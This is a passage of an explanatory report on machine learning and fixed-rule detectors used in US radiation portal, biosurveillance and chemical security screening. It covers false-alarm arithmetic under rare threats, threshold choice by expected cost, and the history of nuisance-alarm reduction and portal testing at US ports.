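# Failures of machine learning detectors in radiation, biological and chemical security sensing

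## What the detectors sense and who acts on their alarms

Governments place sensors at borders and in city air, and give them to emergency crews, to find radioactive material, disease organisms and toxic chemicals before they hurt anyone. Software turns a few of the sensors' readings into alarms, and a person then has to find out what caused each one. For decades the software applied fixed rules written by engineers. Some agencies now add machine learning, in which the software derives its rules from example data, mostly hoping to reduce pointless alarms.

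The best-documented civilian systems are American. Until 2026, the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was responsible for many of them, and federal auditors examined the office repeatedly.

### A truck at a radiation portal

A radiation portal monitor is a fixed detector that measures radiation from vehicles, cargo or people passing through it. In *Radiation Portal Monitor Data File Format for Comprehensive Background Radiation Monitoring*, Bae, Enders and colleagues describe the usual form as two pillars holding gamma and neutron detectors. Gamma rays are high-energy light that many materials emit, including some ordinary building supplies. Far fewer materials emit neutrons, which are particles.

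A radiation sensor records a signal even when the lane is empty, because soil, concrete and the sky are all slightly radioactive. The signal recorded when no threat is present is called the background. The software scores each truck's reading against the background and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Geelhood, Ely and colleagues (2003) compared two fixed alarm rules in *Overview of Portal Monitoring at Border Crossings*. A gross-count rule uses only the amount of radiation detected. An energy-based rule also uses rough information about the radiation's energy to separate naturally radioactive cargo from nuclear material. Where naturally radioactive cargo limited the choice of threshold, the energy-based rule was significantly better at detecting small nuclear sources.

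The alarm goes to an officer of US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). According to *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the officer sends the truck to secondary inspection, where a handheld device is used to identify the radiation's source. At some ports the truck first goes through a second portal to confirm the alarm. The check usually takes minutes. In tests, replacement portals produced more alarms than the old ones, and CBP officials estimated the extra secondary scanning at 30 to 40 minutes per portal per day.

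If the truck turns out to be full of granite tile, the officer has dealt with a false alarm, which is any alarm raised when no threat is present. It was also a nuisance alarm, which is a false alarm caused by something real but harmless rather than by, for example, a fault in the electronics. A miss is a threat that passes without an alarm.

By finding the tile, the officer also established the ground truth for that truck, meaning whether a threat was present, which is needed to judge whether the alarm was correct. Nobody establishes this for most of the trucks that pass without an alarm. A port can therefore use its own records to count its nuisance alarms, but not the threats its detectors missed.

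### An air filter and a hospital record

Biosurveillance is the collection and analysis of environmental or health data to find biological threats early. The United States does its environmental biosurveillance mainly through BioWatch, a programme that has run since 2003. According to GAO, BioWatch collectors draw air through filters in more than 30 jurisdictions, and local public health staff gather the filters every day and take them to a laboratory. The alarm is a positive laboratory test for a biological agent of concern, not the output of software at the collector.

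State and local health officials receive the test result from an air filter and have to work out, with federal partners, whether it means an attack. A filter can wait most of a day before anyone collects it, and it must then be transported and tested, so people have already breathed the sampled air by the time officials get the result. Further tests and a search for sick patients take more time.

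Other biosurveillance systems monitor people's health rather than the air. Software might compare today's emergency-room visits for fever with the number expected for the season, or pick out news reports of an unusual illness. The National Biosurveillance Integration Center, a DHS-run collaboration of 14 federal partners, compiles such information from open news sources and from commercial and federal data. Officials told GAO that in fiscal year 2021 the center produced more than 635 reports and sent them to 350 state, local, tribal and territorial agencies and 27 federal agencies.

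No handheld device can check an alert drawn from health data, so an epidemiologist phones hospitals, reads patient records and waits for laboratory tests on the patients, which can take days or weeks. Sometimes the epidemiologist finds that a clinic triggered the alert by changing how it codes visits.

### A chemical detector in someone's hand

One common type of portable chemical detector gives molecules of vapour an electric charge and times their drift through a tube. Another shines a laser on a sample and records the light that scatters back. In both, software compares the resulting pattern with a library of stored patterns and reports a substance, a family of substances or no match.

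The alarm goes to whoever is holding the instrument, who may be a firefighter, a soldier or a border officer. CBP officers, for example, use a chemical analyzer on unknown substances, according to GAO's *Land Port Inspections*. The usual check is to repeat the reading and then try a second instrument that works on a different physical principle, which takes minutes. If doubt remains, a laboratory can analyse a sample in hours or days, provided there is one to send. A vapour may have blown away before anyone can collect it. Meanwhile, the person holding the instrument has to decide whether to move people back.

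Chemical detection has had less of a national programme behind it than the portals or BioWatch. DHS ran a pilot in five jurisdictions from 2010 to 2015, but GAO found that CWMD had not continued it. In 2022 CWMD officials described their chemical efforts as a work in progress. As a result, there is less operational data on chemical alarms, and more of the evidence has to come from laboratory research.

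The table compares the pathways and splits biosurveillance into its two halves. The times are rough orders of magnitude, and hard cases take longer in every column.

| | Radiation portal | Air filter (BioWatch) | Health-data alert | Chemical detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Gamma rays and neutrons from a passing vehicle | Biological material caught on a filter | Counts and reports of illness | A pattern from vapour or from a sample |
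| What the software decides | Whether the reading is far enough from background to stop the vehicle | Nothing at the collector; a laboratory test gives the result | Whether illness is above the expected level | Whether the pattern matches a stored substance |
| Who receives the alarm | CBP officer at the port | State and local health officials, with federal partners | Analysts and health departments | The person holding the instrument |
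| How they check it | Handheld identifier, sometimes after a second portal | More laboratory tests and a search for patients | Calls to hospitals, patient records, tests on patients | Repeat reading, second instrument, laboratory |
| How long the check takes | Usually minutes | Hours to days, after up to a day's wait for collection | Days or weeks | Minutes on the spot, hours or days in a laboratory |

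### Thresholds, classifiers and anomaly detectors

"Detector" can mean different kinds of software, which fail in different ways. Suppose a hypothetical gate sensor gives every truck two numbers, one for strength and one for colour. Ordinary trucks measure about 100 for strength and 3 for colour. Trucks carrying tile come through every day and measure 180 and 4. One morning a truck measures 110 and 9.

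A fixed threshold of 150 on strength stops every load of tile and lets an occasional truck through. The rule is crude, but anyone can understand it, and the same reading will produce the same result next year.

A classifier is software trained on labelled examples to assign each reading to a known category. Engineers give it readings labelled "ordinary", "tile" and "medical source", and it learns how the groups differ. It can then recognise a load of tile and raise no alarm. If a truck's reading fits none of these categories, a simple classifier still assigns it to the nearest one, perhaps "medical source", possibly with a high score for that category.

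An anomaly detector learns what normal readings look like and raises an alarm when a reading departs from them. After a month of traffic at this gate, a reading of 180 and 4 counts as normal, so tile passes. A truck with an unusual reading sets off an alarm, as does the first delivery of a harmless new product, but the alarm does not show the officer what is inside. If the engineers had trained the software at a port with no tile trade, tile would set it off as well.

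Machine learning classifiers and anomaly detectors normally produce a score, and someone still has to choose the threshold score for stopping a truck.

Much can go wrong after that choice. Real threats are so rare that even a small error rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. New cargo, a new season or a sensor whose response drifts with age can make the data unlike what the software learned from. Smugglers and attackers can study the detector and try to evade it. People who receive the alarms may start dismissing them after too many false ones, or may take the absence of an alarm as proof that no threat is present.

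### How much of this is learned software today

Radiation portals are the clearest case of machine learning in daily use. CBP officials told GAO that by April 2022 the agency had added machine learning software to at least 60 portals at US seaports and intended to extend it to land borders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) developed the software, which is called ERNIE (Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection and Evaluation). It analyses data from existing portals, according to LLNL's *Lab technologies continue to protect the nation*, so a port can adopt it without buying new detectors.

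DHS planned 216 replacement portals, and officials hoped that machine learning might also reduce nuisance alarms from these new detectors. The learning could start only after the portals were in place, and the officials did not know how long the improvement would take. According to GAO's follow-up, CWMD later abandoned a planned second phase of replacements but continued buying portals under the first.

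CBP also uses machine learning in its cargo imaging, which is easy to confuse with the portals. *Non-Intrusive Inspection and Detection for Border Security* (2021), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes work on developing and deploying several algorithms for CBP's inspection equipment. An X-ray scanner makes a picture of the cargo, whereas a portal measures radiation the cargo gives off, so good results in imaging are not evidence about how well the portals perform.

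Researchers are still developing software for radiation detectors. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) uses a technique that breaks each reading into a small number of additive parts. *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) addresses the problem of adapting a classifier to conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Detectors may use such methods in the future, but an agency's purchase records are a better guide to what is in use now.

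Biological detection is further behind. BD21, a planned successor to BioWatch, was meant to combine fast air sensors with an anomaly detector. GAO's *Biodefense*, published in May 2021, found that nobody had developed and used such algorithms for biodetection in a civilian city. Five years later, DHS was still surveying the market. In *Biosurveillance and Biological Detection Capabilities*, a request for information with answers due by 5 June 2026, DHS asks vendors whether their product has been field tested, how mature it is, and what its false positive and false negative characteristics are. These questions suggest that DHS does not yet have a proven machine learning biodetector in cities.

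Official inventories count AI uses but are a poor guide to their quality. The 2025 DHS inventory listed 238 AI uses, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). In February 2024, GAO found that DHS did not confirm whether the entries in its inventory were AI; officials said that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* examined the 2024 inventory and found that only 16 percent of the uses DHS had sourced from contractors reported any performance metrics.

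Anyone overseeing these systems also has to find out who now owns them. The DHS appropriations act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in April 2026, dismantled CWMD, the office to which many audits of these detectors address their recommendations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, support for the portals and the buying of large detection systems went to CBP, the biosurveillance center to the Office of the Secretary, and the Biological Support Program to the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The administration's request for 2027 would move the biosurveillance center again, to the department's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency.

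### What agencies keep secret

Agencies have a sound reason to withhold detection performance, since a full account of what a detector finds would also show smugglers what it misses. They also withhold information about upkeep. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022) is an audit of how the two agencies looked after the portals. It is marked "For Official Use Only", and the public version is redacted. The main finding is in the title, but the redacted version is a weak basis for judging how serious the problem was.

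The public evidence is skewed towards nuisance alarms. An agency can announce that these fell without helping an adversary much, and the saving in officers' time makes good news, but the matching figure for detection tends to stay secret. Readers need both figures because, as GAO points out in a footnote, raising a detector's threshold reduces nuisance alarms but increases misses. Good software can reduce nuisance alarms without increasing misses, but readers cannot tell from the nuisance figure alone whether better software or a higher threshold caused the drop.

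Even full disclosure would leave gaps, because there are too few real attacks and smuggled weapons to measure a detector's performance against. Testers therefore use substitutes such as the injected test, in which they add a simulated threat signal to recorded background data. Geelhood and colleagues recommended simulated sources as early as 2003. The detection rate from such a test depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real threat, which may also be secret. An overseer with access should ask for the nuisance alarm rate and the detection rate from the same test at the same threshold, because a published fall in nuisance alarms alone is evidence about officers' workload, not about how well the detector finds threats.

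## Setting an alarm threshold when threats are rare

Setting a detector's alarm threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for one more detection. Intuition is a poor guide to that choice when threats are very rare. Even if a detector at a busy border alarms on only one harmless truck in a thousand, nearly all its alarms will still be false. This is true of fixed rules, classifiers and anomaly detectors, because the share of alarms that are false depends only on how common threats are and how often the detector errs.

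### Why nearly all the alarms are false

Let p be the base rate, the share of screened items that contain a real threat. Let d be the detection rate, the share of threats that set off an alarm, and f the false alarm rate, the share of harmless items that do. Among N items, Np contain a threat and produce Npd true alarms. The other N(1 − p) are harmless and produce N(1 − p)f false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that come from a real threat. N cancels, leaving a form of Bayes' rule:

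PPV = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

In an invented example, ten million trucks pass through a country's portals and one carries a threat. The detector catches 90% of threats and has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms against 0.9 expected detections, so only about 0.009% of its alarms, or one in 11,000, will be real. Perfect detection would raise that share only to 0.01%. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 9 in 100 million. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, testers would need about 33 million harmless passages without one false alarm.

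The alarm still carries information, because it multiplies the odds of a threat by d/f, here 900, raising them from one in 10 million to one in 11,000. Accuracy is close to useless as a measure, because a detector that never alarmed would classify 99.99999% of these trucks correctly, more than the 99.9% that the detector in the example gets right.

The share of alarms that are real usually depends more on the base rate than on the quality of the test. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council worked this out for lie detectors, where the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a test is set to catch half of the liars. If half of the people tested were lying, as might be true of criminal suspects, 81% of those who failed would be liars. In a workforce with one liar per thousand, 0.4% of those who failed the same test would be.

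For the same reason, a PPV measured in a trial does not apply in the field. Testers need many threats to measure the detection rate. If they included 1,000 in 10,000 readings, the detector in the example would raise 900 true alarms and 9 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be real.

A classifier's scores also depend on how common threats were in its training data. If half the training readings contained a threat, a score of 99% may be correct for that data. But when only one reading in 10 million contains a threat, a reading with that score has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing one.

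### The trade-off curve

Each threshold gives a detector one detection rate and one false alarm rate. The trade-off curve, or receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold. It starts where nothing sets off an alarm and ends where everything does, and random guessing would follow the straight diagonal between those points. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve, while better software can raise the curve, giving more detections at the same false alarm rate.

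Developers often summarise the curve by the area under it. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But the area covers false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and a port can tolerate only a narrow range at the low end.

Two more invented detectors show how badly this can mislead. Detector A catches 90% of threats with no false alarms but cannot tell the other 10% from ordinary cargo, so its area is 0.95. Detector B catches nothing until its false alarm rate reaches 0.1%, then catches everything, so its area is 0.999. If the port only has enough staff to check 5,000 alarms in 10 million passages, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.05%, and B will never find a threat.

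Specialists disagree about the remedy. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to validating image analysis, favours average precision, which summarises PPV across thresholds, and gives an example with an ROC area of 0.95 but an average precision of only 0.32. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that precision-based areas are not generally better for rare events. These areas rise more when mistakes among the highest scores are fixed, while the ROC area rises equally for every fix. The researchers recommend the ROC area where misses are especially harmful, reasoning that the threshold will then be low. Cargo screening fits this advice poorly, because a miss could be disastrous but the limited number of officers keeps the threshold high.

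Average precision also depends on the share of threats in the test data, which in security testing always differs from the real share. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns that such a difference can change even the ranking of competing classifiers.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no reason to call the area under the ROC curve misleading, since it measures only how well the scores separate two groups. They add that no value of it shows that a model is useful. That seems right, so an overseer should instead ask a vendor for the detection rate at a false alarm rate the staff can handle, and for the number of harmless readings used to estimate that false alarm rate.

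### Many sensors, all day long

A sensor that monitors a street makes decisions all day, whereas a truck passes a portal only once. If each harmless reading has probability f of triggering a false alarm, n decisions on such readings produce nf false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which passes one half after about 700 decisions when f is 0.1%.

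In *Sequential nonparametric tests for a change in distribution* (2016), Madrid Padilla, Athey and colleagues studied this problem with a radiation detector they drove around a Texas campus in a golf cart. The detector took a reading every two seconds. If it made a separate decision on each reading, it would make 43,200 decisions a day, and a 0.1% false alarm rate would mean about 43 false alarms a day from one sensor and 4,300 from a hundred.

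Their answer was to start from the number of false alarms that the operators will tolerate over a period and work back to the threshold. Their method is a statistical anomaly test that compares recent readings with a recorded background. They proved that

expected false alarms ≤ 2TL · exp(−2c²)

where T is the number of time steps, L is how many steps back the test looks, and c is the threshold. The bound grows in proportion to T but shrinks very fast as c rises. With the L they used in their worked example, a thousand times as many readings would need a threshold only about a quarter higher. The price is slower detection, because a weak source has to build up more evidence before it crosses the line.

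The bound also assumes that the recorded background is correct. A harmless source missing from the survey can set off alarms that the formula does not count. These false alarms come in clusters, since the same load of tile may trip every portal it passes, so a second test may add less than it seems to.

A Livermore manager told the Associated Press (2011) that the biological monitoring program BioWatch had to "make millions of measurements and never have a single false positive". According to the National Academies, BioWatch's laboratory tests had produced a few dozen positives from millions of samples by 2011, none shown to be an attack. A threshold rules out false alarms only if no harmless sample ever scores above it, and a threshold that high may miss real threats.

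### Choosing a threshold by expected cost

The standard way to choose is to put a price on both kinds of error. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, define C as the cost of a miss divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. If staff respond to every alarm and to nothing else, the expected cost per screened item, in units of one false alarm, is

(1 − p)f + Cp(1 − d)

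The first term is the loss from false alarms and the second is the loss from misses. The best threshold minimizes their sum. Lowering the threshold raises both d and f, and it reduces the sum as long as Cp times the gain in d exceeds (1 − p) times the rise in f.

The difficulty is estimating p, the probability that a passage carries a threat. Suppose a hypothetical detector has two settings. The strict one catches 60% of threats with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, and the loose one catches 90% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A miss costs 100,000 times as much as a false alarm. The table gives the expected cost of 10 million passages, again in units of one false alarm.

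| Base rate | Ignore every alarm | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,400 | 10,100 | Ignore |
| 1 in 100 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 | Strict |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 41,000 | 20,000 | Loose |

A hundredfold uncertainty about the base rate is realistic, and it is enough to cover all three answers. *Is Screening Cargo Containers for Smuggled Nuclear Threats Worthwhile?* (Merrick and McLay, 2010) allowed for the same range. Its central figure, one container in 2 billion, is based on a guess that there was a 10% chance of one smuggling attempt in ten years.

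Errors in C matter as much as errors in p, because the formula multiplies C by p. Even people who know the stakes well disagree about how bad each kind of error is. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on ovarian tumours, and report that clinicians' preferred thresholds ranged from a 5% to a 40% chance of cancer. A surgeon who uses the 5% threshold accepts up to 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, compared with up to three for every two at 40%.

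When the base rate isn't known precisely, Merrick and McLay suggest calculating the value at which the decision changes, then asking experts only whether they believe the true rate is above or below it. In the table, the loose setting overtakes the strict one at about one threat in 33 million. Judging whether the true rate is above or below that value is still hard for an intelligence analyst, but it is easier than estimating the base rate p itself. As the National Research Council notes, base rates in screening are never known, but people can put rough bounds on them.

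### Axelsson's argument and the reply to it

The best-known argument for prioritizing a low false alarm rate comes from computer security. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At that false alarm rate, cutting detection to 70% would lower the share of real alarms only to 58%. With perfect detection but a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would fall to about 2%, and Axelsson expected that people would no longer care when the alarm went off.

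Axelsson concluded that detectors are limited more by their ability to suppress false alarms than by their ability to recognise attacks. In the published tests Axelsson compared, the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates far above the requirement. Three other detectors came close to meeting it, but only one of them worked by matching known attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that cybersecurity still lacked a clear understanding of what a low false alarm rate is.

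The argument's standard for an acceptable alarm is weak. Axelsson assumed that operators would lose faith if half the alarms were false, and based this on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested it in computer security. How people respond to frequent false alarms is a real problem, but that does not mean every detector needs a PPV of 50%.

Ulvila and Gaffney reject any fixed minimum, such as Axelsson's, for the share of alarms that must be real. Under their rule, an alarm is worth answering whenever its probability of being real exceeds 1/(1 + C), where C is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. They analyzed a detector resembling one from a 1998 military test, with C set to 500. Answering its alarms had the lowest expected cost at any base rate from about 7 in 100 million to 7 in 1,000. At the bottom of that range, only about one alarm in 500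 is real. At the military test's base rate, the detector setting with the lowest expected cost would make about 24% of alarms real, which fails Axelsson's standard.

In the 10-million-truck example, clearing 10,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one officer's working year. The detector would have a 90% chance of flagging the one truck carrying a threat. That is worth the work if the check after each alarm is reliable and a miss would be catastrophic.

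Both conditions need supporting figures, however. Merrick and McLay modelled fixed-rule portals with assumed error rates and put the cost of a dirty-bomb attack at $40 billion. Their false alarms came mainly from naturally radioactive cargo. After an alarm, the expected loss from letting a container through was about $320, but they priced an inspection at $600, so on their central figures officers should not open the container. By the same arithmetic, a check that cost less than about $290 would have been worthwhile. Calling a miss catastrophic is also not enough without a figure for its cost, C, because a large enough C would justify opening every container, whether or not it set off an alarm.

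The value of screening also depends on how much it deters smuggling. Merrick and McLay found that screening was worth its cost if ending it would make a smuggling attempt at least 60% more likely. This held in their model even though nobody inspected the containers that set off alarms. A smuggler who found that out would have little reason to stay away. The National Research Council makes a similar point about polygraphs, which deter far fewer people if everyone is known to pass.

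The reply to Axelsson is strongest at a truck lane, where a false alarm delays a driver by a few minutes, and much weaker where an alarm means clearing a stadium or closing an airport. The researchers who spoke to the Associated Press feared that one false result that shut down an Olympic Games would destroy trust in BioWatch. When a false alarm would do that much damage, the best threshold is higher, even though a missed attack would be just as deadly.

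## Reducing nuisance alarms at radiation portals

A false alarm delays a truck by only minutes, but US ports have dealt with hundreds of thousands of them a year. Over two decades, federal agencies have tried to reduce that number by buying better detectors, retuning the old ones and adding machine learning. Retuning reduced the number of alarms, as did machine learning at at least one port. It is much less clear whether the portals still detect threats as well as before, and software that suppresses alarms makes this harder to determine.

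### The size of the problem

The portal fleet grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001. GAO counted 670 portals in December 2005 and put the fleet at almost 1,400 in *Radiation Portal Monitors* (2016). CBP had 1,250 in October 2020, according to DHS OIG's redacted audit, *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance of Radiation Portal Monitor Systems* (2022). Ashby (2022) reported more than 1,300 active systems in *PNNL Technology Can Be Deployed To Help Ports Detect Dirty Bombs, Radiation*. Ashby directs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which tests, installs and calibrates the portals. The later counts may differ because some include portals that others leave out.

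CBP screened about 24.3 million containers through radiation portals in fiscal year 2011, according to DHS OIG's *United States Customs and Border Protection's Radiation Portal Monitors at Seaports* (2013).

The number of alarms is less certain. In *Radionuclide identification algorithm for organic scintillator-based radiation portal monitor*, Paff, Di Fulvio and colleagues put it at hundreds of thousands a year in the United States and described nearly all of them as nuisance alarms. Countries around the world report only a handful of seizures of nuclear or radiological material each year.

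PNNL's *Radiation Detectors at U.S. Ports of Entry Now Operate More Effectively, Efficiently* (2016) reported that retuning had removed more than 230,000 alarms a year. Alarm rates fell by an average of 78% at the seaports involved and 44% at the land crossings. If those averages also held for the total number of alarms, the retuned portals had produced roughly 295,000 to 520,000 a year before the change.

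### Why ordinary cargo sets off plastic detectors

Most portals contain slabs of plastic that flash when a gamma ray strikes them. Plastic is cheap, so engineers can make the slabs large enough to count many gamma rays in the few seconds a truck takes to pass.

Plastic is much worse at showing which material the radiation came from. The brightness of each flash depends on how much energy the gamma ray left in the detector, and in plastic a gamma ray usually bounces off an electron and leaves only part of its energy. Suppose a material emits gamma rays with 100 units of energy. One might leave 15 units in the plastic, the next 60 and the next 40, so the readings spread over a wide range. In certain crystals, many of the rays leave all 100 units, so the readings form a peak at 100. Each radioactive material has its own set of peaks, which software can use to work out which material is present.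 Few portals use crystals because they cost far more than plastic.

Granite, ceramic tile and fertiliser contain a little natural radioactivity, and a truckload of any of them can emit enough gamma rays to set off a portal's alarm. A person scanned or treated with a radioactive drug can also set it off, sometimes for months afterwards. Portals with plastic detectors do little to help officers distinguish these sources from dangerous ones. Even a good crystal detector may collect too few gamma rays in a few seconds to identify the source reliably.

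### Retuning the portals already in place

The first large reduction in nuisance alarms came without machine learning. PNNL had originally given most portals the same settings, which emphasised the total amount of radiation. In April 2014 it began replacing them with Revised Operational Settings. Analysts studied each portal's records and its cargo, estimated the effects of several alternative settings, and let CBP choose. Technicians then applied the chosen settings at the portal's annual calibration.

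The new settings rely more on the energy-based rule, which is still fixed. The settings came from data analysis, but the portal does not adjust based on the trucks that pass afterwards.

By January 2016 PNNL had retuned portals at the 26 top seaports and 16 important land crossings, along with all the mobile units. It estimated that this saved more than 57,000 hours of processing a year, or about 15 minutes for each alarm avoided. It also reported that CBP had moved more than 88 officers to other work. The two figures don't match well, since 57,000 hours is only about 650 per officer. Presumably the staffing figure includes officers who had been standing by for alarms as well as those clearing them.

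PNNL wrote that the retuned portals also detect threats better, but gave no figure for detection. The claim is plausible, given what Geelhood and colleagues had found about energy-based rules. However, CBP chose settings portal by portal, so detection could improve on average nationally even if CBP accepted more misses at one location in exchange for shorter queues. To check for this, an overseer would need the detection estimate that accompanied each choice.

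### Neural networks and ERNIE

A neural network is a classifier that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match labelled examples. At a portal, its inputs could be the counts from each panel as the truck moves past, and its output could be a score for each type of cargo. It might find useful combinations of readings that no engineer would have written as a rule. But it needs many labelled examples of threats, and real traffic supplies almost none, so developers have to simulate them.

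There is little public evidence of how neural networks perform at working ports, and prospective buyers currently have no independent benchmark for judging one. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* cites several deep learning methods for radiation detection, but its comparison of five detection methods includes none of them. It also excludes private companies' software, which the researchers could not test because it is proprietary.

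ERNIE, the Livermore laboratory's software, has a longer public record. *User Interface Design and Development for the Enhanced Radiological Nuclear Inspection* (Dueno Ortiz, Jacomb-Hood and colleagues, 2013) describes it as a tool to support officers' decisions. The software reduces a portal's measurement to a set of summary numbers, passes them to a learned model and shows the officer a recommended action. Carnegie Mellon University and PNNL also worked on the project. The officers' screen went through at least 12 revisions as the agencies commented on it.

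Three years later ERNIE was running at a working port, but only to collect data silently, according to *Optimizing the Performance of Radionuclide Identification Software in the Hunt for Nuclear* (Fotion, 2016), a report from an internship at Livermore. A silent period like this is valuable because officers still respond to the old alarms, which lets the developers see what was in a truck that their software would have let through.

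Fotion worked on RNAK, a related program that shares some code with ERNIE and identifies the radioactive materials in a reading. The test score gave less weight to materials that rarely turn up, on the reasoning that errors on them should matter less. That suits a program for identifying everyday cargo, but it would be a bad way to approve a threat detector, because officers almost never encounter the materials that matter most.

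CBP officials told GAO that nuisance alarms had fallen tenfold at one seaport with machine learning software on its portals, the trade publication HSToday reported. If that drop came on top of the average reduction from retuning, a port that once had 1,000 nuisance alarms would now have 22. But the officials gave a figure for only one port out of an unknown number, without alarm counts, dates or a detection rate. LLNL's *Lab technologies continue to protect the nation against explosives, radiological and nuclear terrorism* credits ERNIE with improving detection and reducing false alarms, also without figures.

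### The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal

DHS had already tried to solve the problem with better hardware. The Advanced Spectroscopic Portal (ASP) measured gamma-ray energies finely enough to identify many radioactive materials. DHS's Domestic Nuclear Detection Office, a predecessor of CWMD, expected it to reduce both missed threats and innocent alarms, according to GAO (2009). Each ASP cost six times as much as an existing portal, and GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2007) found that the office's cost-benefit analysis did not support its decision to buy them. Congress would not fund a full purchase until the Secretary of Homeland Security certified that the ASP was significantly more effective.

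In a field test at a container terminal, the ASP reduced the number of nuisance alarms that needed secondary inspection tenfold, according to Physics Today's *New radiation detectors for US ports leave lawmakers skeptical*. The disputed tests were those meant to show that it could find threats.

In September 2007 GAO told Congress that the office had made practice runs with almost all the materials it later used in the formal tests. It had then let the contractors collect the data and adjust their systems to identify those materials. The systems may have been able to identify nuclear materials in general, but the test results could no longer show it. Developers need measurements of real nuclear material to build identification software, but a fair test also requires other materials and arrangements that are kept back until the software is final.

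An independent team commissioned by the secretary partly agreed with GAO. According to Physics Today, the team found that the tests were not designed to assess the range of the ASP's performance, and that DHS had not properly linked the results to what would happen at a port. GAO later criticised the DHS report on another round of tests for not fully disclosing how limited the results were. According to Security Debrief, GAO called the reporting "potentially misleading", and DHS disagreed with two of GAO's three recommendations.

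The National Academies suggested in 2009 that DHS alternate between computer models and physical tests. Testers would use a model to predict how the portal will perform on an untested load, then run the load and use the result to correct the model. They cannot test every combination of cargo and threat, so a model's record of correct predictions is the best available reason to trust the portal on untested cases.

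Magnison reported in *Bad news all around for DHS cargo technology programs* that, after five years of work, a GAO director described the ASP scanners as only "marginally" better than the first generation. DHS gave up on certification in 2011, and the ASP never replaced the fleet. The ASP's software predates the machine learning now in use, but its history matters for interpreting the tenfold figure for the newer software. The ASP also had a tenfold figure, and it still failed because DHS could not show a large enough gain in finding threats.

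### Replacing the old portals

The existing portals lasted longer than expected. In 2016 GAO reported that nearly 100% of the fleet was working and that, with maintenance and spare parts, it could run until at least 2030. DHS therefore dropped its plan to replace the whole fleet and decided to buy between 150 and 250 improved commercial portals for busy ports. It projected a 99% drop in nuisance alarms.

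DHS wanted such a large reduction because it would allow remote operation, in which officers do other work until an alarm sounds. According to Ashby, remote operation could cut the number of officers needed for radiation scanning at the country's largest seaport from more than 60 to six. But at some busy ports, the retuned portals still alarmed too often for remote operation.

Tests of the new portals that ended in February 2020 found problems requiring more than 100 corrective actions, and by 2022 DHS expected to finish the purchase more than three years late, HSToday reported. The new portals had a higher nuisance alarm rate than the old ones, but retuning and machine learning had already improved the old ones before the comparison.

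CBP officials blamed part of the excess on a requirement to detect threats they considered improbable. Each threat added to the requirement means the portal must alarm on another kind of reading, and some harmless cargo will produce similar readings. The disagreement over the requirement was about how likely those threats were and how much harm missing one would do. CWMD was buying the portals, while CBP's officers would have to clear the alarms, so neither agency bore the full consequences of its own preference.

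According to GAO's latest account, CWMD was still trying to reduce nuisance alarms in the new portals. It abandoned the second phase of replacement, which might have used an open design like RAPTER, a prototype described in Sandia National Laboratories' *Redesigning radiation monitors at U.S. ports*. Sandia and PNNL specified a portal made of separate modules that different companies could supply, and Sandia built a working example. DHS intended the design to eventually replace more than 1,400 portals, but with the second phase abandoned, RAPTER looks more like a demonstration than a planned replacement.

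Its modular design would let an agency install new alarm software without changing the detectors, and gather data for developing the next version. A port could get better software sooner, but each update would need a new test, because a test certificate would apply only to the version tested.

### A model of the background

Detectors that measure energy finely enough to identify materials also allow a more detailed model of the background. Much of the published research uses crystal detectors of this kind, mounted on roadside poles or in vehicles. The results show how learned background models behave, but they do not transfer directly to plastic portals, which provide much less energy information.

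A gamma-ray spectrum is a tally of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) represents every spectrum as a sum of a few fixed shapes in varying amounts:

X ≈ WH

Each column of X is a recorded spectrum and each column of W is a shape. H holds the amount of each shape in each spectrum. None of the numbers in W or H may be negative, because gamma rays from different sources add together and never cancel.

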